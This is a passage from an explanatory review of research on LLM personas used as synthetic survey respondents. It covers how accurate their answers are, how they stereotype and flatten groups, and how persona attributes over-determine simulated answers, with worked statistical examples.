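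The scoring is secret, but Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working out the weights from the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. Random answers average out to the centre of the compass, so a model near the centre may be moderate or may hardly be responding to the statements. The centre is also not the average position of any population.

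In the reconstruction, random answering gives the economic score a variance of 3.91 and the social score a variance of 1.54, so a single random respondent would typically land about 2 points from the centre. Llama's characters were on average only about 1.5 points from the centre of their cloud. Spread alone is therefore weak evidence that the model distinguishes between people. The opposite movements of the business and history characters are better evidence, because random answers would not produce them.

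Finally, the quiz score depends on how the model is prompted. Röttger and colleagues found that several GPT models of the time never picked any of the four options unless the prompt forced them to. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewording the prompt shifts a model's score. In the 2025 persona study, rewording moved the average position of Mistral's characters by about 1.6 points, roughly as far as a typical character was from that average.

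### The same respondents with and without a persona

Researchers can test whether personas improve accuracy by asking a model the same survey questions with and without a persona, then comparing both sets of answers with those of real respondents. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using 31 questions that Americans had answered in the World Values Survey. They tested two open models, Llama-2-13B from 2023 and the newer but smaller Qwen3-4B. Each persona included up to eight facts about the respondent: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Each model answered for more than 2,300 people, for a total of over 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

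They scored the answers in two ways. The first score is the share of answers that exactly matched the real person's. The second gives partial credit for close answers on questions with ordered options, so if the person chose "strongly agree", "agree" scores higher than "disagree".

| | Exact matches | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B without persona | 37.0% | 0.621 |
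| Llama-2-13B with persona | 36.6% | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B without persona | 39.1% | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-4B with persona | 39.8% | 0.627 |

Both models did much better than random guessing, but about as well without a persona as with one. None of the overall differences was statistically significant.

The persona made little difference to the score on most questions, and the largest gains and losses came from a few. For instance, both models matched people's confidence in the United Nations more often when given a persona.

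Personas also affected some groups differently from others, which the averages don't show. Without personas, Llama-2-13B matched 34.7 percent of answers from people on low incomes and 37.9 percent from people on middle incomes. With personas, the figures were 36.6 and 36.7 percent, so the gap nearly closed, but partly because the model got worse for the middle group. Among people who had never had a job, exact matches fell from 39.2 to 30.6 percent. The biggest changes tended to be in small groups, where a few answers can alter the result, and with more than 40 groups in the comparison, some large changes are likely to occur by chance. The losses are a reason to check subgroups, but they don't prove that personas reduce accuracy for any particular one.

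The study has other limits. Each model answered only once per person and question, and neither model was close to the best available in 2026. The personas left out each person's party, ideology and earlier opinions. The study is therefore good evidence that a list of demographic facts may fail to help, but it does not show that every persona would fail.

### When attributes do help

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* reports a more favourable result, based partly on the same American data. The researchers added the German part of the World Values Survey and a general social survey from each country, and tested six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to predict answers to 20 questions from each survey, the 10 on which real people agreed most and the 10 on which they disagreed most. Each persona had five attributes,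 which could include the person's other opinions.

On average, the models' results were closer to the human ones with personas than without them. Personas worked best on the questions that divided people most. Without personas, the models did better on questions where most people agreed than on those that divided them.

The results differ from those of Taday Morocho and colleagues at least partly because the scoring was different. The study compared percentages for the whole sample and did not check whether each persona's answers matched those of its own respondent. If real people split 50–50 on a question, a model without a persona that always gives its most likely answer will split 100–0. If personas change half of those answers, the split becomes 50–50 and the model gets a perfect score, even if the wrong half changed. Some of the improvement on divisive questions could therefore come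 from the extra variety alone.

But variety probably isn't the whole explanation, because the choice of attributes also mattered. The researchers compared six ways of choosing the five attributes. The best results came from the attributes most strongly correlated with the answer among real people, and from those most useful for predicting it in a statistical model. Choosing attributes whose wording resembled the question worked less well, as did letting the language model choose. The researchers conclude that a persona needs attributes that correlate with the answer being predicted.

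This fits the weak results for demographic personas. If men and women give nearly the same answers to a question, adding gender to the persona can hardly improve the estimate, but it may still change the model's answer. To find out which attributes correlate with the answer, a researcher needs human answers to the same question or a similar one, but the silicon sample was often supposed to replace those human answers.

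### A country's name

A single attribute can greatly improve some estimates without improving others. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two small open models from 2024 on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, using 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. For each question, Wang correlated the model's average for each country with the real average. When Qwen 2.5, the better of the two, received only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03, so for a typical question its answers gave almost no indication of which countries would score higher.

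Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52, and the name alone did equally well. A full profile of 20 facts, including education, income and political orientation, lowered the median to 0.44. Including household income made the results worse even on questions about income.

Wang also replaced the country name in the full profile with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. This made answers less accurate on questions whose answer scales ran in the usual direction. The median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one.

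The model could order countries, but it could barely predict how people within a country differed. Within a country, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.028. A simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, so the facts contained some information that the models failed to use. When Wang reran the same personas, 95 percent of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random variation between runs.

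Part of the problem was that, for most questions, the prompt gave only a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5, and did not say what the ends meant. On questions where a low number meant strong agreement, the model often ranked the countries backwards. Naming the ends of the scale largely fixed this. On the 22 questions in that test, it also raised the median correlation for individuals from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below the regression's.

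Even the country estimates were less useful than a correlation of 0.52 suggests. Wang also estimated each country's results by averaging real survey results from other countries in its region. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, this method had an average error of 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the model with full profiles. A researcher who already has survey data from nearby countries would do better to use that data than the model. Larger models might narrow the gap, but Wang did not test any.

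### The ceiling on what a persona can predict

Even a perfect model could not have predicted most individual answers in these studies from the personas. In the bypass example from the previous section, 70 percent of homeowners and 40 percent of renters want the new road. A model given only "homeowner" as a persona cannot work out which homeowners are in the 70 percent.

We can calculate this limit from the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the mean is 0.55 and the variance of the real answers is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. If everybody gave the average for their group, 0.7 or 0.4, each value would be 0.15 away from the mean and the variance would be 0.15² = 0.0225. Housing therefore explains 0.0225 / 0.2475, or about 9 percent, of the variance in people's answers. The other 91 percent is disagreement within the two groups.

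The same reasoning works for any profile. Let Y be a person's answer, X the profile and f(X) the model's prediction from it. The average squared error is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The first term on the right is the disagreement among people who share a profile, which no model can reduce without more information about them. The second is the model's error in estimating the conditional mean, the average answer of people with that profile. A perfect model would reduce this error to zero.

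A language model's general knowledge does not remove this limit. Its training text may help it work out that about 70 percent of homeowners want the bypass, which is valuable if nobody has asked them. But if two homeowners have identical prompts, the model cannot tell from them that one will say yes and the other no. Drawing answers at random makes the simulated answers differ, but those differences are unrelated to the ones between the real homeowners. Asking the model to expand the profile into a life story does not help either, because it makes up the details it adds, such as a drive to work through heavy traffic. A true fact about the person's commute could raise the limit. The main exception to the limit is a profile so specific that the model recognises someone from its training text.

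Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the practical limit on how much a persona can improve a model's accuracy. They examined ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Facts about the raters, mostly demographic, explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variation in their ratings. For the 2012 American presidential vote, facts that included political attitudes explained 72 percent of the variation, which helps explain why the early GPT-3 vote predictions succeeded.

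Hu and Collier then compared language models with regression on 21 survey questions, using two sets of personal facts for each. The models did better when the facts explained more of the variation in the answers in the regression. One of the best, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, captured 81 percent of the variation that the regression explained, and no model beat the regression. This was a respectable result, since the regression had been fitted to the human answers and the language models had not. But when the facts explained less than 10 percent of the variation, the models often captured none of it. Wang's results fit this pattern, since a correlation of 0.210 means the regression explained only about 4 percent.

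Their regressions give a rough and probably low estimate of the ceiling, because they add up the effect of each fact separately and miss combinations, such as a fact that matters only for young people. A model that could use such combinations might do better than the regressions without exceeding the true ceiling.

The limit also applies only to predictions about individuals. In the bypass example, housing explains only 9 percent of the variation, but random draws at the true rates still reproduce the results for the whole town and both groups. Low explained variation therefore doesn't justify a poor topline or subgroup estimate. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far when it calls the small share of explained variation a "realistic ceiling" on how closely demographic personas can match the distribution of human answers.

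Despite this ceiling, a model's answers can depend on the persona more strongly than real people's answers do. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. If party explains 10 percent of the variation among real people and 50 percent in a silicon sample, the sample overstates how well party predicts people's answers.

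## When a simulated answer is a stereotype

Critics of silicon samples often say that language models answer in stereotypes. People use that word for several different faults, but testing for it requires a single definition. A useful definition is that a silicon sample stereotypes a group when its answers correlate more strongly with group membership than real people's answers do.

By this definition, a single answer cannot be a stereotype. A synthetic homeowner who wants the bypass agrees with 70 percent of real homeowners. The answers become a stereotype only when all the synthetic homeowners want it.

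### How to measure a stereotype

Researchers can split the variance of a set of answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)]

Y is the answer and G is the person's group. The first part is the variance between groups, which comes from differences in their averages, and the second is the variance within groups, which comes from disagreement among their members. Among the real residents in the bypass example, housing accounts for about 9 percent of the total variance. For the model that gave everyone their group's more likely answer, the variance is 0.25 between groups and zero within them, so housing accounts for all of it.

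The group's share can be too high because the model pushes the groups apart (exaggeration) or because it makes the members of each group too alike (flattening). On a yes-or-no question the two faults are hard to tell apart, because the percentage of yes answers in a group determines the variance within it. That variance is 0.21 if 70 percent of the group say yes, and about 0.02 if 98 percent do.

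Either fault can occur alone on a rating scale. Suppose the residents rate the bypass from 0 to 100. The table shows invented results for real people and for five models, each wrong in a different way. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows how far a typical person is from their group's average.

| | Homeowners' average | Renters' average | Standard deviation within groups | Share of variance explained by housing |
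|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 56 | 44 | 19 | 9% |
| Gap too wide | 62 | 38 | 19 | 29% |
| Too little disagreement | 56 | 44 | 6 | 50% |
| Gap too narrow, far too little disagreement | 53 | 47 | 4 | 36% |
| Everyone 10 points too favourable | 66 | 54 | 19 | 9% |
| Groups swapped | 44 | 56 | 19 | 9% |

The model with the narrow gap is the easiest to misjudge. Its simulated homeowners and renters differ half as much as real ones, yet housing predicts their ratings four times as well as it predicts real people's. So a study that finds narrow gaps can't rule out stereotyping without also checking how much people within each group disagree.

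The last two models are wrong without stereotyping anyone in this sense. One has a general bias that shifts both groups' answers by the same amount. The other reverses the difference between the groups. If the reversed answers matched a common prejudice, many people would still call them a stereotype, but it would not show up in the variance split.

A true generalisation is not a stereotype by this definition either. Homeowners in this town like the bypass more than renters, and a model that reproduces the real gap between the two groups and the real disagreement within each has described them correctly. A wrong guess about one person also doesn't show that a model stereotypes, because even answers drawn at random at the true rates would be wrong for many individuals.

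The measure can make a model look stereotyped when it isn't, because part of the disagreement among real people is noise. If noise made up a quarter of the variance within groups in the table, housing would explain about 12 percent of the remaining variance, not 9 percent, so a model at 12 percent would not be stereotyping. Small human samples can hide stereotyping, because chance alone makes their group averages differ.

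Comparing the two shares as a ratio also fails when the real groups hardly differ, because the ratio becomes very large or undefined. In such cases, the size of the gap in the model's answers is a better measure to report.

### Do models exaggerate the differences between groups?

Pew's experiment with digital twins, published in September 2026, is one of the main pieces of evidence that simulated answers can be stereotypes. Pew compared several models to test whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

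These two faults probably affect different questions. The model can exaggerate the gap between groups only where it gives them different answers, and a nearly universal answer leaves little room for that. If 98 percent of a sample made up of two equal groups gives the same answer, the groups can differ by at most 4 points.

The twins estimated the overall public mood poorly, and Smith reports that they were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. This is a reason to distrust the subgroup estimates, but a large error is not necessarily a stereotype. A model that leans left in general, for example, could be further off for Republicans than for Democrats without exaggerating how much Republicans agree with each other. Pew is not a neutral judge, because it is a pollster and considers speaking to people essential to measuring public opinion. Its result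 is still important because digital twins are the most detailed kind of persona, so the exaggeration cannot be due to personas that contain only a few demographic facts.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with the World Values Survey and the American General Social Survey. According to *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article on the trade site Pipeline Mag which reports some of the paper's figures, the models made gaps between groups two to four times too wide on attitudes linked to identity. The real gaps can be small. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks, for instance, ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across political categories.

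The same article describes a study that found the opposite. The Nielsen Norman Group, a user-research consultancy, asked 604 professionals and 120 synthetic respondents about the terms they use for their work. Terms from user-experience design were used by 44 percent of real product managers and 93 percent of synthetic ones. The synthetic respondents in general favoured those terms, so the difference between professions was smaller among them than among the real respondents.

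The broadest evidence comes from *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 3 December 2026), which tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The personas described groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others.

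The models' answers for the groups were also less accurate, overall, than simply giving every group the survey's average answer. In the bypass example, using the average would mean putting support at 55 percent among both homeowners and renters, which is 15 points off for each.

A little algebra shows how a model can do worse than that. Let D be the average squared distance between the groups' real results and the survey average. Giving every group the average produces a mean squared error of exactly D. Now suppose a model multiplies every group's distance from the average by k and misses the topline by b. Its mean squared error is

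b² + (k − 1)²D

With a perfect topline, b is zero, and the model beats the average only if k is between 0 and 2. A model that doubles every gap is therefore exactly as accurate as one that ignores the groups, and a model that more than doubles them is worse. The likelier-answer model in the bypass example turns a gap of 30 points into one of 100, so k is 3.3. Its typical error for a group is 35 points, compared with 15 when the average is used as the estimate for every group.

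A model can also fail this comparison just by getting the topline wrong. If groups are typically 5 points from the survey average, a model whose topline is 6 points off will do worse than that average even if it reproduces every gap perfectly. So Ratto's main result does not by itself show that the models stereotype. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the survey average comes from real answers, which nobody would have if the silicon sample were replacing the survey. But the result does show that a researcher who already has a reliable topline could make the group estimates worse by using a model to break it down.

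Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. If a model exaggerated every gap by the same factor, a researcher could correct the results by shrinking them all equally, but no single scaling factor can fix gaps that are in the wrong order. The three models also distorted groups differently, sometimes even the same group on the same question, so a correction worked out for one model might not work for another.

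Models do not always exaggerate group differences. Morris and colleagues found that one pipeline pulled the parties towards an even split. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of how models use respondents' demographic details, found that models generally made groups look too alike. They kept differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes, most strongly for religion and ethnic origin.

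Ratto's results differ on this point too. The other study found that differences in circumstances survived, but on specific questions the models in Ratto's study erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, while sharpening differences by education, sex and race. The studies used different questions and data, and "circumstances" may not mean the same thing in both. Until someone tests the same questions with both procedures, there is no good rule for predicting which gaps a model will widen or narrow.

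A weaker claim, that models tie opinion to group membership too tightly, could still be true in most cases. The table of invented models shows that this can happen even where the gaps are too narrow. Bang and colleagues found that party explained several times too much of the variation in simulated answers, which supports the claim for one attribute. To extend it to others, researchers would have to report the variance within groups alongside the gaps.

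### Real people whom no simulated respondent resembles

Checking disagreement one question at a time can also miss a lot, because a sample might have the right percentages on every question but consist of people with combinations of opinions that almost no real person holds. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore treated each person's answers to 100 questions as one profile and checked how close every real person was to the most similar simulated one.

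Their main measure is the respondent coverage gap. To calculate it, they find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated respondent, and take the 95th percentile, which is the distance that 95 percent of the real people fall within. They then divide it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person:

Coverage gap = (95th percentile, real to simulated) / (95th percentile, real to real)

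Suppose that 95 percent of real people have a match among the other real people who differs from them on at most 30 of the 100 questions. If it takes 38 differences to find equally many of them a match among the simulated respondents, the coverage gap is 38/30, or about 1.27. A second sample of real people should score about 1, and one did in the researchers' check. (For rating scales, the distance also depends on how far apart the two ratings are.)

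A second measure, the off-support ratio, instead takes the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person and divides it by the same real-to-real figure. A ratio above 1 means that some simulated respondents are unlike any real person in the sample. If the ratio is below 1 while the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated respondents cluster around some kinds of people and leave others out. Kumagae and Kaneko call this contraction, and it is a form of flattening.

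They used Americans' answers to the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 people). They sorted people into groups that shared up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties, and simulated 100 respondents for each group. For comparison, they included three simple statistical methods. One draws each answer separately from the group's real percentages. Another, a Gaussian copula, also accounts for how answers to each pair of questions are correlated. The last, a latent class model, divides the group into two types of people and draws each answer separately from the percentages for one type.

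| | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, election study | Off-support ratio, World Values Survey | Off-support ratio, election study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
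| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Separate draws | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

All six models covered the real people less well than separate draws did. This is a poor result, because separate draws ignore how a person's opinions fit together and so produce some very odd people. But the statistical methods had a large advantage, because the researchers fitted them to real answers from the same groups. They show how much the models miss, but someone without survey data can't use them instead.

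Gemini, Gemma and Llama produced too many respondents who were close to typical people. On the election study, the other three models produced respondents unlike anyone in the human sample. Only the first pattern fits the idea of a stereotype. The second may be closer to incoherence, and part of it could come from the procedure, because each prompt included at most three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers. When the prompt included all the earlier answers, coverage improved for every model on both surveys, but no model did as well as the copula.

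Kumagae and Kaneko also adjusted each model's answers until the percentages for every question matched the human results for the group. This reduced the coverage gap to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the World Values Survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the election study, which is better than separate draws but still worse than the copula and the latent class model. A company that checks its synthetic panel one question at a time would have found nothing wrong with these samples.

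Simulating more people narrowed the coverage gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real people, separate draws nearly closed the gap on the World Values Survey, at 1.003, while the three models tested at that size remained between 1.09 and 1.13. Raising the temperature, the setting for randomness, hardly changed the coverage gap but increased the off-support ratio, so the simulated respondents became stranger without getting much closer to the real people the models had missed.

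Most of these models were small or cheap. The researchers also tried two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on some of the groups. The larger models covered real people somewhat better in three of four comparisons, but both shifted towards contraction, as did two models when they reasoned for longer before answering. More capable models may therefore produce more believable respondents while still leaving out unusual ones, though two surveys of Americans are too few to settle this.

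### Caricature in free text

Variance and distance are easy to calculate for multiple-choice answers, but a virtual focus group produces paragraphs. In these, a persona can be a caricature because it relates everything to being old, Black or conservative, even if none of its individual opinions is wrong. For example, a simulated retired miner asked about baking bread might reply that a lifetime underground taught him the value of honest work.

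Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang proposed an early way to measure this in *CoMPosT* (2023). The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, which define a simulation in their framework. They define caricature through two tests, individuation and exaggeration.

The individuation test checks whether the persona changes what the model writes. The model writes about a topic both as the persona and as an unspecified person, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) tries to tell the two sets of texts apart. If it cannot, the simulation is not a caricature. A persona that can be told apart is not necessarily a caricature either, since a real miner may well write about bread differently from other people, and a simulation that erased that difference would misrepresent him.

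The exaggeration test therefore measures whether the simulated text reflects the persona more than the topic. It uses two sets of reference texts, one with the persona but no particular topic and one with the topic but no particular persona. The researchers find the words that best distinguish the two sets, and use sentences containing those words to mark the ends of a scale. They represent the texts as embeddings, lists of numbers that capture meaning, and calculate whether the simulated text lies towards the persona end or the topic end.

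Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the persona end is (1, 0) and the topic end is (0, 1), the direction from topic to persona is (1, −1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. A text at (0.8, 0.3) has a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the topic-to-persona direction, so it is mostly about being a miner, while a text at (0.3, 0.8) scores −0.41, so it is mostly about bread.

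Cheng and colleagues applied the tests to simulated posts on an online forum and simulated interviews. With GPT-4, the leading model at the time, they found the most caricature in simulations of political and marginalised groups and in those on general, uncontroversial topics. General topics may produce more caricature because the persona is the most distinctive thing in the prompt, while a specific, contested issue gives the model something else to write about.

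The method is easy to use because it needs no human text, but this also limits what it can prove. A high exaggeration score shows that the persona dominates the text. Some real people bring most conversations back to politics or their old job, so only a comparison with what members of the group write would show that the persona dominates too much. The 2023 results also don't show how often current models write caricatures, although anyone could run the same tests on current models.

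### Insiders, outsiders and harm

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared the answers of four language models, including GPT-4, with two sets of human answers in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). The study covered 16 demographic identities and had 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others, who did not belong to it, answered as they imagined a member would.

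They call it "misportrayal" when a model sounds more like outsiders imitating a group than like the group itself, and they found this for a number of identities. They trace it to the training text, in which writers seldom state their own identity. For instance, a passage that mentions a blind person may well come from someone who can see, so a model that learns what follows "a blind person" learns partly how sighted people imagine blindness.

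This test is closer to what most people mean by a stereotype than the variance split is, because it uses actual human stereotypes as a benchmark. It works best when outsiders are wrong about a group. If outsiders' imitations closely resemble what members say, it matters little which of the two a model's answers are closer to.

The models' answers were also less varied than those of the groups' members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this flattening to training that rewards likely text, which makes minority views within a group less likely to appear. Identifying a persona by a name common in the group instead of an explicit label reduced misportrayal, and making the output more random reduced flattening, but neither removed the problem.

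They argue that these faults harm the people described as well as researchers who get wrong results. Misportrayal continues a history in which outsiders have spoken for marginalised people and been believed over them. Flattening repeats the old habit of treating everyone in such a group as having the same experience, which hides how the experience of Black women, for example, may differ from that of both Black men and white women. They add that prompting a model with an identity can itself suggest that identity determines what a person thinks.

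Statistical errors do practical harm when someone acts on them. Suppose 40 percent of poor residents and 15 percent of others have trouble getting a doctor's appointment, but a model puts the figure at 20 percent for both. A council that relies on the model will see no reason to open a clinic in the poorer district. Ratto found that models erased this kind of difference on some questions. Exaggeration can also do harm. If 80 percent of a group opposes a party but a model puts the figure at 98 percent, the party may decide that campaigning there isn't worthwhile.

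Across all questions, Ratto also found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Pollsters often find these groups the hardest to recruit, which makes a cheap substitute for them especially tempting. Ratto warns of significant harm if policymakers, or services that counsel people on health and employment, rely on current models to represent these groups.

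Part of the argument would apply even if the model's answers were perfectly accurate, because the people concerned would still lose the chance to speak for themselves. A random sample gives each person a chance of being asked, even though a poll of 1,000 people leaves out almost everyone, and those who are asked can say something the researcher did not expect. This objection to replacing participants seems stronger for a public consultation on disability services than for a survey about shampoo.

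A more serious objection is that human surveys also misrepresent groups. Pew has warned that opt-in polls can be misleading, especially for young and Hispanic adults. Screening out people who answer carelessly for the reward does not always help. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports a test of three screening methods. Matching people to voter records increased the error because it also removed genuine respondents.

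Even an honestly conducted survey often includes too few members of a small group to describe them well. When Pew Research Center (2023) compared six online sources, partly to test their accuracy for subgroups, it aimed for 5,000 adults from each. In a sample that size, a group that makes up 3 percent of the population would have only about 150 people, for a margin of error of about 8 points. Most surveys are much smaller. Published reports can also hide differences within a group. A headline that 60 percent of a group supports a policy doesn't show how the other 40 percent differ from each other.

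This objection is right that the fair comparison is with the survey a researcher would otherwise run, which may be a cheap opt-in poll or nothing at all, but it does not follow that the errors are equally easy to deal with. A larger random sample reduces the margin of error for a small group, whereas generating more synthetic respondents does not correct how a model portrays that group. A survey's original answers also still contain the disagreement that a headline leaves out. Stereotyped results are hard to spot because they look plausible to anyone who shares the stereotype.

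Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that models can supplement human participants, for example in a pilot study. A misleading answer does less harm in a pilot, as long as the people it describes take part in the main study and can contradict it.

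## Why simulated answers follow the persona too closely

A silicon sample stereotypes a group when its answers depend too strongly on membership of that group. Answers can also depend too strongly on a whole profile. If a persona lists a woman's country, age, income and values, a model may answer as if those facts settled her opinion on climate change, although real women with the same profile disagree with one another. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the model's answer far more than the same attributes determine a real person's.

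### Pairing real people with personas

Suchecki and Florès built each of their 14,000 personas from 31 attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as each persona. The questions covered trust in other people, politics, immigration, income differences, obedience and loyalty, climate change, religion and life satisfaction. The real participants had answered the same questions, so every synthetic answer had a human answer to compare it with.

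The researchers then used regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes, separately for the real people and for each model. They tested each regression on people left out of the fitting, so memorising answers could not raise its score. The score, R², which is the share of the variance in the answers that the attributes predict, averaged 0.192 for the real people, 0.695 for Gemini and 0.731 for GPT-5-mini.

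R² can be high just because a model's answers hardly vary. If a model gives 95 of 100 personas the same answer, the persona might perfectly predict the other five without making much difference overall. So Suchecki and Florès also calculated the absolute explained variance (AEV), which measures the variation due to the persona against the total variation among real people:

AEV = R² × Var(synthetic answers) / Var(human answers)

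On average, GPT-5-mini's answers had 0.615 times the variance of the human ones. Multiplying this by 0.731, the average share of the model's variance that the persona explains, gives about 0.45. The published figure is 0.468 because the researchers did the multiplication for each question and then averaged the results. The remaining 0.147 (0.615 − 0.468) is variation that the persona does not explain.

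| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own variance that the persona explains (R²) | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Total variance, in units of human variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance that the persona explains (AEV) | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance that the persona does not explain | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The persona therefore produces 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in real people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's.

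A model that gave every persona the conditional mean, the average answer of real people with that profile, would have an R² of 1, because only the profile would affect its answers, but its AEV would be only 0.192. A high R² therefore shows that disagreement among people with the same profile is missing. An AEV above 0.192 shows that the simulation also exaggerates the differences between people with different profiles.

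The second fault was extreme on some questions. On whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, AEV was about 1.22 for both models and 0.228 for the real people. Differences between personas alone produced more variation in the models' answers than there was in total among the real people's answers.

Interest in politics was the clearest exception. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89 percent of personas, compared with 33 percent of real people. A fifth of the real people said they were not at all interested, but the models gave that answer about once in a thousand times. Because GPT-5-mini's answers varied so little, its AEV on this question was only 0.054, against 0.208 for the real people. This is a general bias that affects nearly every persona alike. Such biases were common, and on a typical question the models' average answer was about half a human standard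 deviation from the real average, often towards the views of someone more politically engaged, more pro-environment and less authoritarian.

### Which attributes drive the answers

The models' answers also depended on different attributes from those that predict real people's answers. Suchecki and Florès measured each attribute's contribution with a Shapley decomposition, in which they added the attributes to the regression in many random orders and averaged the improvement each one made.

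| Share of the predictable variation due to | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Age, income, health and other life circumstances | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

The models gave the most weight to values that resembled the question. One item in the persona records how much the person cares about equal treatment and opportunities. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, this item accounted for 67 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 48 percent in Gemini's. Among real people, it accounted for only 14 percent, while country accounted for 36 percent. Suchecki and Florès call the models' pattern "semantic anchoring."

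*Survey Respondent Surrogates?* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites an older test that shows a similar dependence on closely related attributes. GPT-3.5's vote predictions fell to slightly over 60 percent accuracy when the personas no longer included party and ideology.

The models use more than one or two attributes. A measure of how evenly attributes contribute to the predictable variation gave the equivalent of seven or eight equally important attributes for the models and six for real people.

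If the same few values influence the answers to many questions, those answers will tend to be correlated. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of answers contains. For n questions, it is n² divided by the sum of the squared entries in their n × n correlation table. For two questions that correlate at r, it is 2 / (1 + r²), which is 2 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated.

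For the 15 questions, the participation ratio was 9.67 for real people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Inverting the formula gives a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 among real people and 0.36 to 0.38 in the models. A synthetic respondent's views fit together more neatly than a real person's, even though the models had no access to their earlier answers.

### Close to the typical answer, far from the individual

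Suchecki and Florès used the regression on human answers to estimate the mean answer for each profile. Real people's answers correlated with these estimates at only 0.44, which is the square root of the regression's R² of 0.192.

Write a person's answer as Y = M + e, where M is the conditional mean for their profile and e is everything individual about the answer. Since e is unrelated to M, the covariance of Y and M is just the variance of M. Their correlation is therefore

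Var(M) / √(Var(Y) × Var(M)) = √(Var(M) / Var(Y)) = √0.192 ≈ 0.44

In the bypass example, housing explains 9 percent of the variance, and √0.09 gives the correlation of 0.30 between housing and the answer.

Gemini's answers correlated with the conditional mean at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, so both models' answers were closer to what is typical of a profile than real people's were. This is a modest result, because real people score low due to their individual opinions, and a model that knew the true conditional means would score 1.

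The distance between the answers and the conditional mean can also make the models look better than they are. After correction for each model's general bias, the average squared distance was 0.43 for GPT-5-mini, 0.59 for Gemini and 0.81 for real people, in units of human variance. But giving every persona the overall human average would score about 0.2, less than either model, because the conditional means do not vary much. The correlation is better evidence that the models have learned something about which profiles go with which answers.

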